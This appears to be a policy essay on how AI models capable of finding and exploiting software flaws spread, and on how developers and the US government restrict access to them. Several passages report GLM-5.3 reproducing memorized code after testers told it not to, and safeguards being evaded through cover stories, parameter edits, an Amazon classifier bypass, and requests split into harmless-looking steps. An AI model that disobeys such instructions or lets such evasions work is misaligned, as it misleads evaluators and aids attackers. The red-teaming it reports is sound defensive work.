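### GLM-5.3 and the "critical threshold"

In July, it still seemed that open models might take a long time to repeat the jump. CAISI reported that Kimi K3, the open-weight model it had tested with AISI, scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit.

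Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own figures for the model. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If these figures are right, the head start had almost disappeared for finding flaws but not for exploiting them.

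Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published its conclusions on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, but that "those models have now arrived." *Project Glasswing* (Crosley, 2026) quotes their judgement that "a critical threshold in freely accessible capabilities has now been crossed."

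The main evidence was a comparison on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. This is a large change in the two months since GLM-5.2 came out in June.

ExploitBench uses known flaws, so these results do not show that GLM-5.3 can find new ones. Anthropic's researchers tested that in separate sessions. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious page read any file on a visitor's computer. In another session, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent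 Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. It turned them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. The 20 minutes came from specialists, so a beginner might need much longer or fail.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to slow an attacker. Crosley notes that the model refused none of the exploit tasks. It did refuse every openly malicious request, but when given a cover story, it tried to connect to a simulated target 64% of the time. Anthropic's team also removed most of the model's refusals by editing its parameters, at a computing cost of about $4,400. Within days of the model's release, other people had published similar copies, which Z.ai cannot withdraw.

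There are reasons to discount some of this. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, points to Anthropic's commercial interest and to the heavy computing that GLM-5.3 needs. Other open-weight models scored 0% in Anthropic's tests, so the threshold claim rests on one model family. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model Irregular had tested, but that it completed only three of 13 simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

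Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Results on known flaws may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds new ones. OpenAI had worried about the same kind of contamination with GPT-6 Astra. Memorization matters less for the Chrome session, because the researchers supplied the flaws.

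CAISI and Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with different models. In September, CAISI found it "significantly lower" in cyber capability than the best US models at the time, including restricted ones, and about four months behind them. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, a model from April. The two assessments can both be right if open models had reached the April model's level while closed models had improved further. For a defender with an unpatched machine, the comparison with the April model matters more, because Mythos Preview could already build exploits for many known flaws.

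### Fitting repairs into the delay

According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws during their head start. Someone also has to repair those flaws, and nobody knows what share of the important flaws they represent, so the count doesn't show how many remain for an attacker to find.

Z.ai's disclosure register gives some idea of how slowly findings become public. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that on 18 August the register listed 2,436 flaws, of which 53 were public and the rest still secret. Most of the findings came from a security company and several university laboratories, so they are not purely the work of the model. Some of the secret flaws may already have patches, but every month of secrecy gives someone else more time to find the same flaw.

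Suppose defenders receive a closed model on day 0, find a serious flaw that day and report it at once. The software's maker publishes a patch on day 89, just inside a 90-day limit, and the finder publishes the details 45 days later, on day 134. If open models are four to seven months behind, they reach the same capability between about day 122 and day 213, which leaves users roughly 33 to 124 days to install the patch before then.

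The release of GLM-5.3 is a real case to compare with this range. Z.ai announced the model by 14 August and said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks. If it did, anyone could download the model from about 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement.

| Open model arrives | Time left after the patch | Time left after the details are public |
|---|---|---|
| Day 122 (four months) | 33 days | None; the model arrives 12 days earlier |
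| Day 143 (GLM-5.3 after Mythos Preview) | 54 days | 9 days |
| Day 213 (seven months) | 124 days | 79 days |

A browser that updates within days is safe on all three dates. A bank that patches monthly can barely finish patching in 33 days, and only if the first attempt works. A waterworks that needs a year installs the patch on day 454, about eight months after the latest date in the table.

The middle column matters more than the right-hand one. Attackers can start patch diffing as soon as the patch is out, so keeping the details secret until day 134 offers little protection.

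This is also close to the best case. If defenders find the flaw on day 60 and the repair still takes 89 days, the patch comes out on day 149, after GLM-5.3's release. A flaw in a shared library takes even longer to fix, because every product that includes the library needs its own update. The head start is therefore long enough to protect users of well-maintained products from flaws that defenders find early, but too short for most equipment that is patched slowly, which needs other protection until the patch can be installed.

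### What attackers have used so far

Attackers have used commercial AI products instead of waiting for open models to catch up. One intruder used two such products to break into nine Mexican government agencies and had finished by mid-February 2026, weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ordinary precautions could have closed many of the openings, so the AI probably gave the attacker speed and labour rather than new, undisclosed flaws to exploit.

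A larger case followed in South Korea in October 2026. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported leaks at seven financial firms within a few days, including three of the country's largest banks. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records by 14 October. The stolen data included identity numbers and, in some cases, loan details. Officials said early on that they had found no leak of data that criminals could use directly to make payments, but warned of phone and text-message fraud.

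The attackers apparently avoided the banks' core networks. They tried systems for employees, contractors and loan agents, and probably reused passwords stolen elsewhere. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a freely available Chinese-language program that uses AI to test networks by attacking them. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the attacker had combined ARTEX with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking criminal with a financial motive, though using a Chinese program does not establish where the attack came from.

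If CrowdStrike is right, an attacker used GLM-5.3 in a real attack about five weeks after its parameters became available. That left defenders little time to adapt to the new open model. But the public evidence does not show how much GLM-5.3 contributed, or that the attacker needed it. The head of the Financial Services Commission, which regulates the financial sector, said only that officials could not rule out a role for AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*.

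The defenders' weaknesses are better documented. Shinhan Bank took more than 15 hours to detect its breach, and KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68. Yet these two banks and Hana Bank had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed. There is no public evidence that the attackers in this case or the Mexican one used a zero-day found by AI. Early access to a model that finds software flaws would have done little for a bank whose contractors reused stolen passwords.

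Attacks like these are still a reason to act early, because AI lets one person try to break into many more systems, and weaknesses that once went unnoticed are now likely to attract an intruder. Defenders can fix reused passwords and poor monitoring now, without access to a restricted model or waiting for a software maker's patch.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The first argument that attackers have the advantage is cost. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These figures may be too high, since AISI put the cost of a run of that size at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates for similar models presumably differ because of discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly. On either estimate,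 computing costs will no longer deter many criminals.

Hacking also suits AI models because each step produces an error message, a log or some other result that the model can use to choose its next step. Defenders can use the same feedback to find weaknesses and detect intrusions, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out. But defenders have weaker incentives to share what they learn. A bank that looks for a flaw in a common library pays the whole cost of finding it, while every other user benefits. Each bank may spend less on searching than would be best for the sector.

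Defenders also have advantages. They can search their code for flaws before they release it, leaving attackers only the ones they miss. One repair can protect millions of users once they install it. Restricted models also keep improving, so defenders can get a new head start with each generation. By the time GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, vetted defenders could use Mythos 5.1. In October, RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* reported that a newer, unnamed Anthropic model had built five exploits for widely used software, including one that escaped Chrome's sandbox. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software makers, who fixed them all.

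Open models help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending private code or data to a developer, and a volunteer maintainer can use one without anybody's approval. This matters most for defenders who were left out of the restricted release of Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 was the first comparable model they could use freely.

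Over the long run, the outcome depends partly on whether software runs out of flaws that AI can find. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the sixfold rise in Firefox's monthly fixes will last or fade as Mozilla works through the backlog. If the number fell even as models improved and kept searching, that would be good evidence that defenders were winning, at least for Firefox. A number that stayed high would mean that new code was adding flaws, or new models were finding them, as fast as Mozilla could fix them.

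Attackers probably gain more in the short run, because they can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders have to fix flaws and install the patches. In the long run, defenders have a good chance of gaining the advantage in software that is actively maintained and updates automatically. Their prospects are much worse for old equipment that no longer gets patches. If a model finds a new flaw in such equipment, that helps the attacker, and the owner can only disconnect, shield or replace the machine.

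## How developers restrict who may use these models

To preserve defenders' head start, developers have to choose their users carefully, which is hard because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. For example, a bank's security team may want a working exploit to test a patch, while a thief may want the same exploit to break into the bank.

Developers have tried four forms of restriction. The strictest is to withhold a model from everyone except the developer's staff and the testers it picks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in August, when it delayed the release. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but also from using it to fix vulnerabilities.

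A developer can share a model only with a closed list of partners it chooses. It can also offer identity-checked tiers, which anyone may apply to join, and set out what applicants must prove and what work each tier allows. The least restrictive option is public release with safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and adds separate programs called classifiers, which screen requests and can block them. It also stores conversations for a time to look for patterns of misuse.

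### Anthropic's move from a closed list to applications

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code, test compiled programs without the source code and secure their devices. They could also use it for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Willison says the project included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In a May update, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

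On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

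Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. The closed list of about 200 partners covered at most 0.1% of them, so it could only be a first step.

Later in June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave selected organisations Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. A US export directive interrupted this. On 27 June, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that some organisations were getting Mythos back. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and are the same model with different safeguards.

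Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers on Fable, the public version, block requests for penetration testing and exploit writing, which an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also checks for misuse spread over several requests, and keeps most customers' data for 30 days to do so. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the blocks it eliminated were false alarms. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests got through each version to check this.

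Public release also lets competitors copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. It estimates that its latest protections cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%.

In August, Anthropic gave its business customers narrower access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans source code and recommends patches. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, a qualified person still has to approve each change to the code. This arrangement limits what customers can do with the model more than who can use it, and it suits companies that want their own code checked but don't want to write exploits.

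### Anthropic's current terms

In May, Anthropic started a Cyber Verification Program, which lifted some safeguards on its weaker models for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that on 6 October Anthropic merged this programme with Glasswing and created three tiers. All three now include Mythos 5.2. The second tier's name refers to red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses.

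| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

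Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence applicants must provide. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. An in-house red team must also prove that it has a serious security programme, with evidence such as an ISO 27001 certificate, and that it is skilled, with evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. It must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, and its organisation must vouch for background checks.

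Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Unless users have an exemption, Anthropic keeps their data to watch for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion".

Anthropic tested the tiers on ten challenges, each requiring a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is effectively the same as the model's 67.6% success rate without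 safeguards.

On this test, the classifiers have almost no effect in the second tier, so security there depends on checks before users are admitted, controls on each account and monitoring afterwards.

### OpenAI's tiers and the limits on Astra

OpenAI started by taking applications for access. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* dates OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to February 2026, two months before Glasswing. On 7 May the company added GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It had trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

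OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a known flaw in React, a popular package for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered a scanner to check for the flaw instead. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it against a live address, and broke into a test service in the demonstration.

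In August, OpenAI moved these arrangements into Daybreak, its security product line, and created two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the outer classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to a new, specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining exploits. Sol completed 1.5% with the classifiers on and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the classifiers makes little difference for such requests because Sol has also learned to refuse them. Blue is meant for more ordinary work, such as investigating an intrusion or checking a patch.

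Users in OpenAI's Blue access tier get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless the user's organisation also has Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Red must also be switched on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI does not currently accept applications for Red from individuals, although in August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals.

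Anthropic gives individuals more access in one respect, since a verified researcher can use its strongest cyber model with fewer blocks. But Defense Access excludes exploit writing, so a person working alone cannot get the full offensive functions from either company.

### How the rules treat five hard cases

Suppose a small company writes the software for patient monitors in 60 hospitals. Glasswing's selection criterion would very probably have excluded it, because an attack on the monitors could kill patients but would affect far fewer than 100 million people. Partners could still protect the company indirectly by repairing shared software, such as the operating system the monitors run on, but no partner had a reason to examine the monitors themselves.

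The company could have used weaker public models from the start, which already found many flaws. It had to wait until August for Mythos-level scanning. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reported the wider access on August 24. If the company already paid for Anthropic's business plan, and only then, this probably gave it a head start of about four days over the open model GLM-5.3, compared with 143 days for Glasswing's first partners. It can now apply for Defense Access and expect an answer within days, but that option would have been far more useful in May.

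The volunteers who maintain the picture library can also apply as individuals, but they have to identify themselves, which is awkward for anyone who works under a pseudonym. They may also have to pay. Mythos costs extra on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, and its standard price for developers is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, a scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote one million would cost $200. Since 8 October, Anthropic (2026) has offered open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI has a similar initiative, Patch the Planet, and more than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had joined it by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Many volunteers have no time to run the model themselves, so a free scan with a proposed patch is more useful to them than access.

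A small bank buys most of its software and cannot read the source code, so the best use it could make of a strong model is to attack its own network. That requires Red Team Access, and a bank with two security staff is unlikely to have the certificates and published work that Anthropic wants from an in-house team. Anthropic tells organisations that use outside testers to let the testing firm apply. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. It then needs a second approval to work for customers, who receive only finished results. The bank can use this route, but it has to pay the firm and wait its turn.

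A security researcher in a country without access may have no way to get it. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot explain why a person failed verification. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. That risk is real if a government can order a researcher to use an account on its behalf. But a country's laws are evidence about its government more than about the researcher, who cannot resolve the concern by improving the application.

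Such decisions can change. Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world, and the June expansion included India. A single researcher in a smaller country could not lobby in the same way. *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, announced in November that it had access to the model.

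India's cyber agency, CERT-In, now has access to Mythos but tests it only on small sets of data, because it does not want to expose sensitive government systems to a model on someone else's servers. Any agency or bank that distrusts the developer or the developer's government would face the same problem.

The last case is a vetted user whose account is stolen. A thief with a Red Team account could use a model that performed as well in Anthropic's test as one with no safeguards. Both companies therefore focus on securing logins. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at sign-in, and can withdraw access from anyone who no longer has one registered. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend the requirement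 to Defense Access on 15 December.

Until then, programs can connect to Defense Access with a key, a kind of password for software, that lasts up to seven days. An attack can take much less time than that. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, although the Defense tier's safeguards blocked most multi-stage attacks in Anthropic's test. A hardware key does not help if a thief takes over a computer on which the user has already signed in, so the developer must also detect suspicious activity, such as a hospital's account being used to attack a bank. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor for misuse, but how quickly they would catch such a case is not public.

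OpenAI has had to remove some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It asked those users to apply again.

### Who chooses and who profits

In April, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations would be protected first. It could argue that somebody had to choose quickly, that it knew the model best, and that starting with widely used software protects the most people. This is a good defence of the first few weeks, but it is weaker after six months, by which time Anthropic could have published its criteria and invited applications, as OpenAI had done from the beginning.

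The October terms are an improvement because applicants can now see what evidence they need and can reapply seven days after a refusal, but applicants still have no independent body to appeal to. Outsiders cannot easily judge the selection for the top tier, because Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into the tier without a new review for the models they already use. This gives organisations on the original list an advantage over similar newcomers.

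Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these applicants might pass the capability on. Yet *The Indian Express* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic may have good reasons for both, but a foreign applicant could fairly doubt that it treats all governments alike.

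A second complaint is that restricted access gives admitted firms a commercial advantage. Booz Allen, a US consultancy in the early programme, said one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The company said a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. A rival without access would still have had to charge for the larger team. Firms also use their admission in marketing. Hypernative (2026), which protects blockchain-based finance, presented its acceptance into Anthropic's programme as recognition of its track record.

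Through its partner programme, OpenAI lets approved companies build its cyber models into their own security products and services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among these companies and notes that their customers do not automatically get direct access to the models.

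The reply is that giving vendors access may be the fastest way to reach a small bank, which would rather buy a service than run a model. That is probably right, and it is a reason to admit many competing vendors. If only a few can offer the strongest models, they can charge more, and the customers who most need help may go without. Credits reduce the cost but don't always provide access. Anthropic offers US state and local governments up to $15 million in credits for models including Opus 4.8 but not Mythos, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*.

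### What defenders lose through refusals

Restrictions also hinder defenders who have been granted access. Defenders need offensive tools because reading code cannot show them whether a flaw is dangerous enough to justify an emergency repair, or whether the patch works. They can find out by running an exploit before and after the repair, and can also use it to persuade a sceptical software maker. Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on frontier models. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for this work, completed only 57.3% of the company's advanced requests, and researchers complained of persistent refusals.

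Attackers can often get around a model's safeguards by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Refusals may therefore hinder a defender who describes the task openly more than they hinder a patient attacker.

The argument for separating defenders from the public by identity, instead of refusing everyone, is strong, but it does not show that everyone should have the offensive functions. Most organisations need to scan their own code and sort their alerts, and they can do much of that without an exploit. Independent researchers who have often reported serious flaws have the best complaint. Developers can check their public record, but the companies' higher tiers are closed to them because they work alone. A tier that let these researchers write exploits in an isolated environment run by the developer, with no connection to real targets, would meet much of the need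 at less risk.

### Whether restriction has delayed misuse

There is little public evidence on whether these restrictions work. No attacker is publicly known to have used Mythos Preview against a real target while Anthropic restricted it, and none of the models that CrowdStrike linked to the South Korean bank attacks required admission to a vetted programme. This could be because the restrictions worked and attackers had to use less capable models, or because attackers didn't need a better one. The second explanation is quite plausible, given the reused passwords at the Korean banks.

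The restrictions provided less time than Anthropic had hoped. On 2 June, it expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. About 12 weeks later, one such model, GLM-5.3, was available for download, which is enough for attackers even though the forecast was about many companies.

It is also unclear how defenders used the time. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, but unwire.hk notes that Anthropic has not published the share they fixed. The company conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

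Anthropic and OpenAI could fill some of the gaps by publishing their own records of how many applicants they refused, how many accounts they suspended for misuse, how many vetted accounts thieves took over and how long each takeover went unnoticed. These figures would not reveal customers' code or help attackers much. Comparing organisations admitted in April with similar ones admitted in October would also help show whether early access led to faster repairs and fewer break-ins. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose large, well-defended companies first, but the June group includes water and healthcare organisations that have many counterparts outside the programme.

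## Government control over access, and countries that depend on it

A government can overrule a developer's choice of users. The US Commerce Department did so on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites lawyers who called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

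When Anthropic denies an applicant access, it relies on its terms of service, and the decision covers only its own models. It mainly wants to prevent misuse, and the applicant can reapply. The US government relies on export law, which carries criminal penalties, and can bind every company in its jurisdiction. Its aim is national security, so it may treat a well-run hospital as a risk merely because the hospital is abroad. The hospital cannot easily appeal, because the government's order goes to the developer. It can ask its own government to negotiate, or hope that an American court strikes the order down.

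### When using a model counts as an export

Export law traditionally controls things that cross a border, such as machines, blueprints and source code. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

When an engineer in Toronto asks a model in a Virginia data centre to check some code, the model's parameters stay in Virginia and only text travels to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011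 and 2014 that companies still rely on. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

The government's best reply is that customers can copy a model through distillation, so the model's answers arguably disclose the technology. But the rules already allow a company to give a finished program to a foreign national in the United States, even though a skilled person could reconstruct some of the source code from it. The government has a much stronger case for controlling the parameters, since anyone who has them has the whole model.

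In June 2026, no general rule covered even the parameters. The Biden administration had written one in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide, including people with no connection to military intelligence in those countries.

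### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. The government learned of their report.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

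Accounts differ on whom the suspension covered because Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. It did so because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether he had followed the statute's consultation and public notice process for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

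Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that his second letter let more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government could therefore also restrict a model without a formal order.

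Lutnick lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had been restored only to the approved US organisations, and that the company was still working with the government to restore it to Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. The interruption therefore continued for allied defenders after the export order ended.

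Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

The shutdown probably did not prevent much harm. In Anthropic's tests, every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and its first statement mentioned only minor, known flaws and no exploit code. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

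In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

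### What foreign defenders lost

Companies that had bought access through a cloud platform lost it too, because Anthropic was the one required to comply. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some of these companies had built the models into working systems, which stopped in the middle of tasks. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, since Anthropic was obeying the law.

If a Polish power company had been using Mythos 5 to search its control software for flaws, the order would have left it with an unfinished search and no date for resuming it, while an American power company on Lutnick's list could have resumed after two weeks. Both could have switched to an older Claude model, but they would have missed flaws that only the newer one would find. The damage was probably limited because the models had been out for just three days. The same order after a year of use would be far more disruptive.

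The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, treated the episode as a warning. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes how European institutions waited for access while American ones had it, gained it in only some member states, and then lost it. The ESRB concludes that the EU cannot assume early access to future models, and that a foreign government could use access to put pressure on it. Mistral is the only prominent developer with its headquarters in the EU. The ESRB is concerned that European banks could lack the best defensive models while the criminals attacking them have models that are nearly as good.

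Sovereign access risk is the risk that another state's decision will cut a country off from technology it relies on. Australia, for example, waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*. The same institute's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* criticises Australia for taking access for granted and for confusing data centres on its soil with sovereignty. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so running Fable 5 in a Sydney data centre would not have kept it available to Australians.

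How much this risk matters today is less clear. Woodward and Rogoyski call it mostly a future danger, because most successful break-ins still result from basic security failings. The attacks on the Korean banks fit that view. Access will matter more as attackers use newly found flaws more often.

### The American case for control

A model that finds zero-days and writes exploits would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service. In November 2025, the American company Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its programming agent to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, but the company had little to gain from inventing a misuse of its own product.

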